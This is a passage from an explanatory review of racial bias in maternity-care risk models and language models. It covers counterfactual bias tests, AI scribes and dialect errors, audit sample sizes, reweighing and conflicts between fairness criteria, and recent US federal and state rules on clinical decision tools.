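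Most maternity models have no published comparison of how well they perform for different racial groups. The 2026 review of predicting maternal mortality found that most studies did not report performance by race. *Racial Disparities in Postpartum Morbidity and Mortality* discusses two of the largest US models, one for hemorrhage based on 228,438 births and one for severe maternal morbidity (SMM) based on 261,226 deliveries in Maryland, and concludes that neither study established equal performance across racial groups. Developers are supposed to address fairness under TRIPOD+AI, a reporting guideline for prediction models, but *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models* notes that adherence to such guidelines has historically been very poor.

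There is also little evidence so far that these models have harmed patients, partly because few have been used in patient care. The postpartum review cites a 2025 survey of 39 studies of machine learning for maternal complications and deaths. None of the studies described clinicians using its model in practice.

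## General-purpose language models in maternity care

Patients and clinicians already use general-purpose language models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A pregnant woman may ask one about a symptom, and her doctor may use another to summarize her chart or draft a note. Developers train these models on text from many sources rather than on one hospital's records and labels, so the models' answers can reflect textbooks, websites and popular stereotypes.

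There is little direct evidence on whether general-purpose language models treat Black and White mothers differently. Most studies of these models in maternity care measure whether their answers are accurate and easy to read, and most studies of their racial bias use emergency or pain cases.

### Chatbots for pregnant women and new mothers

Chatbots can give useful general information about pregnancy. In *Enhancing perinatal health patient information through ChatGPT*, experts found ChatGPT's answers on many topics more complete than existing guidelines. *Trust, Safety, and Accuracy* (2026) tested ChatGPT-4o, Perplexity and Gemini on 17 questions, including some about common myths in India, and concluded that ChatGPT and Perplexity could help correct such myths.

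A good general answer can still be unsafe for a particular woman. Rosie is a chatbot that researchers designed with pregnant women and new mothers of color. In a trial of its Spanish version, one user asked when in pregnancy headaches go away. Headaches are common early in pregnancy, but later they can be a sign of preeclampsia, so a safe reply depends on how far along she is and her blood pressure.

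That trial, *Rosie en Español, a Chatbot-Delivered Intervention for Spanish-Speaking, US-Based Latina Mothers*, found that anxiety scores among 15 mothers fell by 2.00 points (95% confidence interval 0.31 to 3.69). Depression scores barely changed. These figures compare the same mothers before and after using Rosie, so their anxiety could have fallen without it.

Penn Medicine, a health system in Philadelphia, has used a chatbot to answer patients' questions after they give birth. Siwicki reports in *Conversational AI improves 'fourth trimester' maternal care at Penn Medicine* that it answers more than 70% of these questions correctly. This can free nurses for harder cases, but only if the chatbot recognizes the questions it cannot answer and passes them on.

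A larger trial will test whether a program that includes a chatbot can help prevent severe complications. According to TrialX's *moms chat and care study*, researchers plan to enroll 674 high-risk Black patients early in pregnancy and compare two versions of the program. The more intensive version includes chatbot monitoring, help getting care and regular video or phone visits, so a benefit would not show that the chatbot itself worked.

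The trial may also be too small. If its patients were split into two equal groups and had the 4.2% complication rate of Black women in the New York City study, each group would have about 14 cases. Even halving the number in one group would not produce a statistically significant difference. However, the trial's patients are at higher risk, which should make an effect easier to detect.

*Postpartum Sense-Making and AI in a Fragmented Care System* (2026) argues that researchers should also examine whether chatbots help women reach formal care. This standard is sensible because advice to call a doctor does little to help a woman who cannot get an appointment.

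### How a counterfactual test works

In a counterfactual test, researchers give a model the same case more than once, changing only the patient's race or another part of her identity. For example, they could describe Dana, the invented patient with a severe headache six days after giving birth, as Black in one version and White in another. If the model recommends the emergency department only when Dana is White, race may have affected its advice.

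Models can give different answers to the same case because they usually choose words partly at random. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, cite a test in which one clinical model changed its action in 8.7% of repeated pairs. For decisions about caution with controlled drugs, the figure was 17.9%.

Rewording a question without changing its meaning can also change a model's answer. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. When they only paraphrased a sentence, it changed 14.1%. The two rates did not differ significantly, so the 14.9% rate is not good evidence of gender bias.

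However, the share of answers that change does not show the direction of the changes. Suppose a model changes its triage advice in 15 of 100 pairs. If it gives the Black patient less urgent advice in eight of them and more urgent advice in seven, the gap is 1 percentage point. If the split is 12 to 3, the gap is 9 points. A test should therefore measure both the number of changes and their direction, as Yang and colleagues recommend. Using such a measure, they found clear gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from short biographies.

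Counterfactual tests also omit many differences between real patients. Most state the patient's race explicitly, which may make a model respond more carefully than a name or dialect would. Young and Matthews cite research in which models made racist decisions based on dialect alone. Keeping insurance, hospital and medical history the same also removes many of the ways racism affects care. A model could pass the test and still give worse advice to women on Medicaid, who are disproportionately Black.

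A model's answers can also differ by race without being biased. For example, a model that follows the aspirin recommendation described earlier, which counts being Black as a risk factor, would fail a test that required identical answers.

### GPT-4 and racial stereotypes

In an early study, Zack and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to invent patients with 18 medical conditions, then compared the patients' race and gender with US statistics. *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models* (Docking, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The two models produced 36,000 cases.

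The researchers subtracted each group's share of real patients from its share of invented ones. If Black patients made up 60% of the invented patients with a disease and 40% of the real ones, the excess would be 20 percentage points.

| Model | Median excess of Black patients, in points | Conditions with an error above 20 points for at least one race |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 15 | 12 of 18 |
| o3-mini | 44 | 14 of 18 |
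| DeepSeek-R1 | 31 | 16 of 18 |

All three models overrepresented Black patients for preeclampsia and other conditions. Black women have a higher risk of preeclampsia, but the models exaggerated the difference. A sample of DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning included statements that a disease was more common in some groups, but no actual figures. The model may have selected what it treated as the most typical patient every time.

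The results matter most for teaching, because students who learn from such cases could see preeclampsia as a Black woman's disease and miss it in others. A model that writes stereotyped cases may not give patients worse advice, and Docking and colleagues did not test whether these stereotypes affect medical decisions.

### Nine models on emergency cases

The largest counterfactual study, *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024), first reported results for 500 invented emergency department cases. Each case had one version with no stated identity and 23 versions that gave the patient's race, gender, income, housing or sexual orientation. Nine models, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2, answered four questions about each version, giving 432,000 responses (500 × 24 × 9 × 4).

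The models rated Black patients as slightly more urgent than patients with no stated identity. Across all nine models, the increases for Black, Native American, unhoused and transgender patients were between 0.015 and 0.018 on a scale from 0 to 1. The usual concern is the opposite, that Black patients' symptoms are taken less seriously.

These small differences are weak evidence by themselves. With 23 groups and a 5% significance threshold, chance alone would produce about one significant result per question. All the groups also shared one comparison group, so if the models happened to rate that group's cases as slightly less urgent, several groups would seem to differ from it at once. The comparison also does not directly measure the gap between Black and White patients.

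The final study, published in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025, was larger. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025) reports that nine models produced more than 1.7 million responses to 1,000 cases, each repeated with 32 different patient backgrounds. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, the models more often directed Black, unhoused and LGBTQIA+ patients toward urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment. These patterns remained after correction for the number of statistical tests.

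Some of the clearest differences were between income groups. The models recommended advanced scans more often for high-income patients and advised no further testing more often for low-income ones. A model that did the same in maternity care could widen the racial gap even if race had no effect on its recommendations, because Black mothers have lower incomes on average.

More care is not necessarily better, because an unneeded mental health assessment, like an unneeded cesarean, could do a mother more harm than good.

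### Tests of newer models

Young and Matthews tested 17 models in November 2026, including GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The models rated patients' pain and chose treatments in six cases written for the study and 50 from an earlier test called Q-Pain. The researchers indicated each patient's identity with either an explicit label or a name, such as Emily Walsh or Lakisha Washington, and compared each version with one about a White man.

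None of the study's 1,386 main comparisons was statistically significant after correction. In 237 of 238 Q-Pain comparisons, the researchers could rule out an average difference of more than a quarter of a point on the 10-point pain scale. When they corrected separately within each model, a few differences remained significant, and those involving Black patients favored those patients.

The results for opioids are less certain. In the first part of the study, on four smaller models, the researchers could not rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points in how often the models recommended strong opioids. The choice of model mattered much more than race. The White man received the higher dose in 6% to 93% of responses, depending on the model and its settings.

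This is good evidence against a large racial bias in pain ratings by these models, but it does not cover their developers' most advanced models. None of the cases could involve childbirth, because each appeared with both male and female patients. The six new cases also described behavior such as pacing or grimacing, which gave the models a clearer sign of pain than a woman's own report would alone.

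Some newer models show small racial differences in their recommendations. *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models* found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended more invasive dental treatment for Black patients than for White patients with the same X-ray. The difference was statistically significant but tiny.

ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, gives health advice to the public. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026) tested it that month with 60 invented cases. Each case had 16 versions, which varied the patient's race and gender, whether the patient faced a barrier to care, and whether the text included a statement that might sway the advice.

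Among the clear cases that needed a doctor within two days, the advice was not urgent enough in 19 of 112 responses for Black patients and 16 of 112 for White patients. The odds ratio was 1.96 (95% confidence interval 0.51 to 7.53), so the study could have missed a large bias in either direction. The prompts also stated race only for Black patients, so the two groups' messages differed by an extra word as well as by race.

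One scenario involved a sleep-deprived new parent with suicidal thoughts. ChatGPT Health did not show its crisis message in any of the 32 responses, although the message appeared every time in some versions of other suicide cases. It was missing for every version of the parent's identity, so a counterfactual test of race alone would not have detected the failure. The written advice was better. In cases like this one, where either emergency care or a doctor's visit within two days was acceptable, 99.5% of responses recommended one of the two.

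The best-known result of *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* is that the system underestimated 52% of emergencies, but that figure comes from only two conditions, asthma and a complication of diabetes. The system recognized stroke, meningitis and two other obvious emergencies every time. For severe high blood pressure with a headache, the test counted advice to see a doctor within two days as a correct answer. That advice could be dangerous for a woman who has just given birth, which is one reason maternity care needs its own tests.

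### Stigmatizing wording in the chart

A model that ignores a stated race may still be affected by how clinicians describe a patient. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intolerance*, gave nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, neutral and stigmatizing notes about sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis and fibromyalgia. In one neutral note, the patient "still has 10/10 pain", while in the stigmatizing version he is "insisting" on it.

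The models chose among four treatment options, which the researchers scored 0, 50, 50 and 100, from least to most comprehensive. Stigmatizing wording lowered the scores, and even one stigmatizing sentence had a significant effect. Such wording affected the models' decisions far more than race, age or gender did. More reasoning before the answer reduced the effect but did not remove it.

The experiment probably overstates the effect of tone. Huang and colleagues meant to change only the wording, but some of the sentences also differed in their facts. One neutral sentence included the patient's usual number of pain crises per year and the fact that he typically needed opioids for them. In the stigmatizing version, he was "narcotic dependent" and a frequent visitor to the emergency department. A doctor could reasonably treat these as different histories.

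This could still create a racial gap, because Black women's notes contain more stigmatizing language, but the average effect may be small. In the northeastern study, the adjusted gap in such language was only about 3.7 percentage points. If such language lowered a model's chance of recommending full treatment by 20 percentage points (an invented figure), the resulting racial gap would be 3.7% × 20, or about 0.7 points. For women with such notes, whatever their race, the chance would fall by the full 20 points.

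When several clinicians have copied the same stigmatizing remark into a patient's chart, a language model's summary could make the problem worse by reducing the copies to one unqualified statement. It could also help by leaving the remark out. There is no good evidence from maternity charts for either effect, so the risk is inferred from how models respond to stigmatizing notes.

### Automatic notes

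An AI scribe records a visit, turns the speech into text and uses a language model to draft the clinician's note. *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared 66,297 sections of these drafts from outpatient clinics in California with the final versions. The drafts came from two commercial products that the clinics tried between late 2023 and mid-2025.

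At least one of 251 stigmatizing terms appeared in 21.4% of the drafts and 24.0% of the final versions. Clinicians therefore added such terms more often than they removed them. The table shows how often they did so for some terms.

| Term | Times added | Times removed |
|---|---|---|
| states | 1,176 | 67 |
| control | 831 | 1,101 |
| believes | 481 | 619 |
| uncontrolled | 333 | 96 |
| refused | 109 | 12 |

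The totals are a poor measure of how much stigma the notes contained. "Control" and "believes" accounted for more than half of all the terms counted in the drafts, and "control" often has a harmless medical meaning, as in "blood pressure control". The totals also included "non-alcoholic". The increase in "refused" is more worrying, because clinicians can often describe the same decision with a more neutral word.

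Zhou and colleagues do not report results by race, so their study cannot show whether AI scribes narrow or widen the racial gap in stigmatizing language. It does suggest that a doctor's review won't reliably remove such language. The scribes worked mainly from conversations, so the results do not show what happens when a model summarizes an old chart.

Drafts can also contain factual errors. Zhou and colleagues cite a study that found an average of 13.9 errors per visit in scribes' transcripts, 19.5% of which reached the note, or about 2.7 per note. *Ambient AI Scribes as Emerging Infrastructure in the Learning Health System* describes cases in which scribes added examination findings that were not part of the visit or left out symptoms important for safety. If a note omits a headache, the next doctor might not suspect preeclampsia.

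### Speech recognition and dialect

Speech recognition software makes more mistakes with Black speakers on average. Researchers usually measure this with the word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) ÷ words actually spoken

*Automatic Speech Recognition in Healthcare in the Post-LLM Era* cites a study of home health care in which Amazon's general transcription service had a median word error rate of 50% for Black patients and 33% for White patients. An earlier study by Koenecke and colleagues found error rates twice as high for Black speakers as for White speakers.

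Developers have trained speech recognition systems mostly on standard American English. Many Black Americans speak African American English, which *Toward Responsible ASR for African American English Speakers* (2025) describes as a language variety with its own consistent rules. In this dialect, "my head be hurting" means that the pain keeps coming back. If the software drops "be", a recurring headache can appear in the note as a single one, which could matter a great deal for a woman who has just given birth.

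The gap in the finished notes could be smaller, because a language model can often work out a misheard word from the rest of the conversation. But if the same share of errors reached the notes for both groups, Black patients' notes would have about 50% more errors, based on the home care figures (50 ÷ 33 = 1.5). Those figures come from an older type of system that did not use a large language model, so they do not apply directly to current scribes.

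Few studies have checked how well current scribes work for different groups. *Beyond Time Saved* notes that most published evaluations involve English-speaking patients in straightforward visits. Women who need an interpreter face an additional risk because scribes can carry the interpreter's mistakes into the clinical notes. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* found that this happened in simulated visits in English and Spanish.

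## Finding and reducing the bias

A hospital can audit a model for racial bias by running it on past patients with known outcomes and comparing its sensitivity and calibration by race. The method is simple, but few hospitals have enough cases to do it well.

### How many patients an audit needs

Suppose a hospital has records on 2,000 Black patients, and 1.8% of them had severe maternal morbidity (SMM). That is only 36 cases. If the model flagged about 70% of them, the standard error of its sensitivity is:

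√(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 36) = 0.076

The 95% confidence interval (±1.96 standard errors) runs from about 55% to 85%, so the audit could not distinguish a model that misses nearly half of Black women's complications from one that misses about one in seven.

Narrowing the interval to 5 percentage points either way would take about 320 cases, which means data on about 18,000 Black patients. A hospital with 1,000 births to Black women a year would need 18 years to collect that data, and its care and coding would change in the meantime.

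Small numbers also make miscalibration hard to detect. If the model's scores for these 2,000 women added up to 27 expected cases, that would be a quarter fewer than the 36 that occurred, but the difference would not be statistically significant.

Auditors need even more data if they combine race with other characteristics. La Cava, Cohen and Aysola (2025), in *The future of algorithmic nondiscrimination compliance in the affordable care act*, divided 198,823 emergency admissions at a Boston hospital by race, sex, age and language. Only about 65% of the groups were large enough to reliably detect a difference between outcome rates of 20% and 50%. Only 20% of the groups were large enough to detect a difference between rates of 40% and 50%.

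Hospitals can pool their data, but the combined result can hide a model's poor performance at one hospital. An audit should at least report the confidence interval for each group.

### Checking the charts

An audit based on billing codes cannot detect errors in the codes. To find them, clinicians can read a sample of charts without seeing the model's scores and judge whether each woman had the complication. The sample has to include women with no code for it, since reading only the coded charts would reveal false positives but not missed cases.

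Missed cases are rare, so a random sample would find few. Suppose 1,900 women have no code. Reviewers could read all 100 charts with a warning sign, such as a transfer to intensive care, and a random 100 of the other 1,800. Each case found in that random sample would count as 18, so the estimate would be rough. At 15 minutes a chart, reading the 200 charts would take clinicians 50 hours.

Chart review cannot find an illness that nobody noticed or wrote down. For depression, a hospital can instead give every woman a questionnaire and use the score as the label. *Building a Machine Learning Model to Predict Postpartum Depression* reports that the diagnosis code alone identified 9.9% of women at one hospital as having the condition, compared with an estimated national rate of 18.56%. Questionnaires have their own racial biases, as described earlier, but they do not depend on a clinician deciding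 to make a diagnosis.

### Three ways to change the training

Developers can also keep a biased label and try to correct for it during training. In a 2021 IBM study, *Comparison of Methods to Reduce Bias From Clinical Prediction Models*, Park, Hu and colleagues compared three ways of doing so. They predicted postpartum depression and mental health service use from the Medicaid claims of Black and White women who had given birth.

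White women made up 55% of the group and were more likely to be diagnosed with depression. HealthExec's *IBM examines best methods to reduce bias around AI in healthcare* reports that earlier research more often found higher rates among women from racial minorities. Park and colleagues took this discrepancy as a sign that clinicians were missing depression in Black women.

The simplest method was to remove race from the data. Another, called Prejudice Remover, adds a fairness penalty to the usual one:

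total penalty = prediction penalty + η × dependence of the scores on race

The developer chooses η. A higher value makes the scores depend less on race but usually makes them less accurate on the recorded labels.

The third method, reweighing, gives some training examples more influence than others. The weight for women of a given race with a given label is:

weight = share of women of that race × share of women with that label ÷ share of women with both

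In the earlier example of two equal groups, 12% of group A and 6% of group B had a recorded diagnosis of depression. A diagnosed woman in group B gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.09 ÷ 0.03 = 1.5, and one in group A gets 0.5 × 0.09 ÷ 0.06 = 0.75. After weighting, the recorded rate is 9% in both groups, so group membership no longer helps the model predict the label.

The table shows the effect of reweighing in the IBM study, as reported in the review *Evaluation and Mitigation of Racial Bias in Clinical Machine Learning Models*. The flag ratio is the share of Black women the model flagged divided by the share of White women it flagged. The sensitivity gap is the model's sensitivity for Black women minus its sensitivity for White women, in percentage points.

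| Predicted outcome | Flag ratio, before | Flag ratio, after | Sensitivity gap, before | Sensitivity gap, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Postpartum depression | 0.31 | 0.79 | −19 | +2 |
| Use of mental health services | 0.45 | 0.85 | −11 | −2 |

Reweighing reduced the bias more than removing race did, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Comparison of methods to reduce bias from clinical prediction models*. This fits the earlier evidence that a model can learn bias even without race as an input.

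Reweighing also worked with a better label, depression screening results. When Wong and colleagues applied it to their models, the gap between racial groups in the share of positive screens the models missed fell significantly, to 1.8 percentage points.

### When the fairness measure uses a biased label

These results may be worse than they look, at least for models trained on diagnoses. The IBM study measured sensitivity as the share of *recorded* cases that the model flagged, which cannot show how many undiagnosed women the model missed.

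Suppose 200 women in each group have depression, and clinicians diagnose 120 of them in group A and 60 in group B. In both groups, a model flags 80% of the diagnosed women and 40% of the women whose depression was missed. An audit that treats the diagnoses as correct would find a sensitivity of 80% in both groups. But the model has flagged 96 + 32 = 128 of the women with depression in group A and 48 + 56 = 104 in group B, so its true sensitivity is 64% in group A and 52% in group B.

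Reweighing cannot recover the true rate either. In the example with recorded rates of 12% and 6%, the true rate was 20% in both groups, but reweighing gives both a rate of 9%, less than half the true one. If depression were more common in group B, equal scores would understate that group's relative risk.

*Preparing for the bedside* tested five ways of reducing bias in a postpartum depression model. It acknowledges that the rates recorded at the researchers' medical center probably reflected who received treatment, not who was ill. Correcting the label is therefore usually better than correcting the training, but it takes more resources.

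### Why fairness criteria conflict

Even with perfect labels, a model that makes errors cannot satisfy every reasonable definition of fairness when the true rates differ between groups. Suppose SMM affects 1.8% of Black women and 0.9% of White women, and a model has 70% sensitivity and a 10% false-positive rate in both groups. The table shows the result for 10,000 women in each group.

| | Black women | White women |
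|---|---|---|
| Had the complication | 180 | 90 |
| Correctly flagged | 126 | 63 |
| Wrongly flagged | 982 | 991 |
| Positive predictive value | 11.4% | 6.0% |

A flag is almost twice as likely to be correct for a Black woman, although the model makes errors at the same rates in both groups. The reason is that:

odds that a flag is correct = odds of having the complication × sensitivity ÷ false-positive rate

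If Black and White women have different odds of having the complication, at least one of the positive predictive value, the false-positive rate and the share of missed cases must differ between them too. Giving White women's flags the same positive predictive value as Black women's, without missing more White women's cases, would require cutting White women's false-positive rate to about 5%. Healthy Black women would then receive false alarms at twice the rate of healthy White women. La Cava and colleagues point out that neither more data nor a separate model for each group removes this conflict.

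One recommendation is to choose the fairness measure according to which error does more harm. If a flag leads a nurse to call a woman after birth, missing a case is much worse than making an unnecessary call, so equal sensitivity across racial groups is a sensible goal. If the flag leads to a drug test or a report to child protective services, false alarms matter more.

Some of these conflicts may also come from the labels. When two groups have the same rate of illness but different rates of diagnosis, the labels may make a trade-off appear where none exists.

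### Changing how clinicians write

Clinician training aims to prevent bias before it reaches the record. *Racial Disparities in Postpartum Morbidity and Mortality* reports that studies of implicit-bias training found gains in clinicians' knowledge, awareness and communication, but none showed a reduction in severe complications or deaths. These outcomes are rare, so a small training study would be unlikely to detect an effect. Still, better scores on a course questionnaire are weak evidence that training reduces complications or deaths.

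Software could also alert clinicians to stigmatizing words as they type, but the alerts would interrupt their work. In the earlier example of a classifier applied to ordinary notes, only about a quarter of the flags were correct. Clinicians who get three false alerts for every useful one will probably start to ignore the alerts, or may leave real symptoms out of the chart to avoid triggering them.

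A short list of words such as "refused" would cause fewer false alarms. But replacing a word does not change what the clinician thinks of the patient, so cleaner notes do not prove that care is better.

Patients can check most of their own notes, which federal rules have made available to them electronically since 2021. Clinicians might write more carefully if they know that a patient may read the note. A woman can also ask the hospital to correct a mistake, such as a record that she refused a test nobody offered her. However, clinicians may leave out sensitive but useful information, such as violence at home, if they fear that a partner will read it.

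It is still unclear whether alerts or patient access have changed maternity care. A good trial would randomly assign clinicians to use an alert, then measure both the wording of their notes and what happened to their patients, such as how quickly staff treated pain or high blood pressure.

### Care that follows a warning

A risk score helps a woman only if someone acts on it. Suppose a model flags 70% of the women who will have complications, among both Black and White women, but staff reach 80% of the flagged White women and 60% of the flagged Black women. The program then reaches 56% of the White women who will have complications and 42% of the Black women, although the model is equally sensitive for both groups.

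Two studies described in the postpartum review give reason to expect such gaps. In one, of 18,050 patients with preeclampsia, Black patients had 0.77 times White patients' odds of seeing a primary care doctor or cardiologist within a year. In the other, of 365 patients with severe bleeding, Black patients had 0.55 times White patients' odds of receiving more advanced treatment (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.98). The second estimate is imprecise, but it concerns a decision that hospitals can standardize.

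A hemorrhage bundle is a set of steps that a hospital follows for every patient. Typically, staff assess the risk of bleeding on admission, measure blood loss instead of estimating it by eye, keep supplies on a cart and escalate treatment at fixed thresholds. This leaves less room for a clinician to underestimate one woman's bleeding. The main costs are equipment, drills and staff time.

Before one group of hospitals adopted a bundle, 28.6% of Black patients and 19.8% of White patients with hemorrhage had a severe complication. Afterward, complications became less common and the gap narrowed. In a statewide program reported in 2026, severe complications from hemorrhage, not counting transfusions, fell by 54.7% among Black patients, and the ratio of their rate to White patients' fell from 2.2 to 0.9.

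Nearly all of the narrowing came from better outcomes for Black patients. Their rate fell by 54.7%, which would have lowered the ratio to 1.0 if White patients' rate had stayed the same. The actual ratio of 0.9 implies that White patients' rate rose by about a tenth, perhaps by chance.

Before-and-after comparisons like these cannot rule out other causes. Measuring blood loss can also make results look better than they are. Suppose 20 of 100 patients with recorded hemorrhage have a severe complication, a rate of 20%. If careful measurement identifies 50 more patients with mild hemorrhages, the rate falls to 13% even though nobody's health has improved. Calculating the rate of severe complications among all births avoids this problem.

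Even so, bundles have the best evidence of any approach for narrowing the racial gap in complications. Hospitals can use them without a prediction model, and a model that identifies women at high risk of bleeding would do little good in a hospital that responds slowly when they bleed.

A doula is a trained companion who gives emotional and practical help but no medical treatment. Among 298 matched pairs of women on Medicaid, those with a doula had 0.43 times the odds of postpartum depression or anxiety of those without one (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.82). Matching cannot account for every difference between the two groups. A program that provided doulas to Black women in one city reported that fewer of them missed their postpartum visit. Neither result shows that doulas prevent deaths or narrow the racial gap in severe complications.

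Insurance can make follow-up possible but does not guarantee it. By July 2026, 49 states and Washington, DC, had extended Medicaid coverage to a full year after birth. When the federal government kept women enrolled during the pandemic, the share without insurance fell by 6.6 percentage points from 16.7%, but postpartum visits and depressive symptoms did not change significantly.

### The federal rule on decision tools

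Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination by race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programs that receive federal money. In 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a rule that applies this ban to the tools clinicians use to make decisions about patients. The rule covers paper flowcharts as well as software, according to Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions*. Hospitals are responsible for how they use a tool even if another company built it, as McDermott's *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools* explains.

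Since May 2025, hospitals have also had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race or another protected characteristic as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. This requirement was still in force in late 2026. A federal court struck down the rule's provisions on gender identity in October 2025, but a notice in the Federal Register (2026) confirms that the rest stands.

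In July 2026, HHS made a separate change that may weaken the rule in practice. It ended liability for disparate impact under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, the law that helped desegregate hospitals. A policy has a disparate impact if it harms one group more than another, whether or not the harm was intended. HHS argued that the old regulations went beyond the law and encouraged hospitals to make decisions by race to avoid enforcement. It will still consider statistical gaps as evidence of intentional discrimination.

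LeadingAge, an association of nonprofit providers of services for older people, says the change applies only to Title VI. But Section 1557 relies on Title VI and other civil rights laws for enforcement, so it is unclear how far a patient could now pursue a claim that a model had an unequal effect by race. Such claims matter because few developers set out to discriminate. La Cava and colleagues expected most cases about decision tools to rest on disparate impact.

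The July rule also deleted a provision that had let programs give special consideration to race to reach groups they were not serving adequately. That could make hospitals more cautious about programs such as doulas for Black women. Hospitals may also hesitate to set different model thresholds by race, even where this would equalize the share of cases the model misses in each group.

The National Health Law Program's *1557 Final Rule Protects Against Bias in Health Care Algorithms* supports the rule on decision tools and argues that its broad wording allows its protections to cover new technology. Holding hospitals responsible also gives them a reason to demand evidence from developers before buying a tool.

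La Cava and colleagues support the rule's aim but criticize its design. The duty to look for problems covers only tools that use a protected characteristic as an input, and the cost-based tool described earlier did not use race. A language model that reads notes could also fall outside this duty, although the general ban on discrimination would still apply. The rule may also lead hospitals to choose tools that do not use race, even if they work less well for Black women.

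Compliance could take much longer than HHS assumed. It allowed one hour for an organization to review all its tools, but experts took ten months to review a single two-variable formula for kidney function. La Cava and colleagues propose a standard guide, with lighter requirements for small hospitals. This seems sensible, because a rural hospital with a few dozen births to Black women a year could not carry out a meaningful audit alone.

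### Transparency rules and state laws

Hospitals will soon have less information to help them meet these duties. Since January 2025, federally certified health record software has had to give users 31 details about any predictive tool it offers, in a summary often called a model card. *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) reports that these details include the training data, the intended patients, the known risks and how well the tool performed.

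In October 2026 the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of HHS, finalized a rule that eliminates the model cards. The rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), takes effect on December 27, 2026, except for a few provisions that take effect on January 1, 2027. It removes 14 of ONC's 60 certification criteria, down from the 34 ONC originally proposed removing.

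According to the law firm Reed Smith, ONC argued for removing model cards because nobody had shown that they were clinically useful. Vaidya (2026) reports in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* that the whole rule should save about $1.5 billion, but that figure covers much more than model cards. One objection, made in a legal analysis on Mondaq, was that the cards were among the only federal transparency requirements for AI in health care.

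Both arguments have some merit. A busy obstetrician is unlikely to read 31 details about a risk score. But the hospital's buyers and auditors could use them, and the cards had less than two years to show any benefit. Without the cards, a hospital can still require the same information in its contract, though a small hospital has little power to insist on it.

State laws address only part of the problem. A 2019 California law requires hospitals to give implicit-bias training to staff who care for women during pregnancy and birth. Hospitals can meet this requirement at fairly low cost, but the evidence that such training improves mothers' health is weak. Another California law, in force since 2025, requires health facilities to tell patients when generative AI wrote a message about their care, unless a licensed clinician reviewed it. It does not require them to show that the model works equally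 well for Black and White patients.
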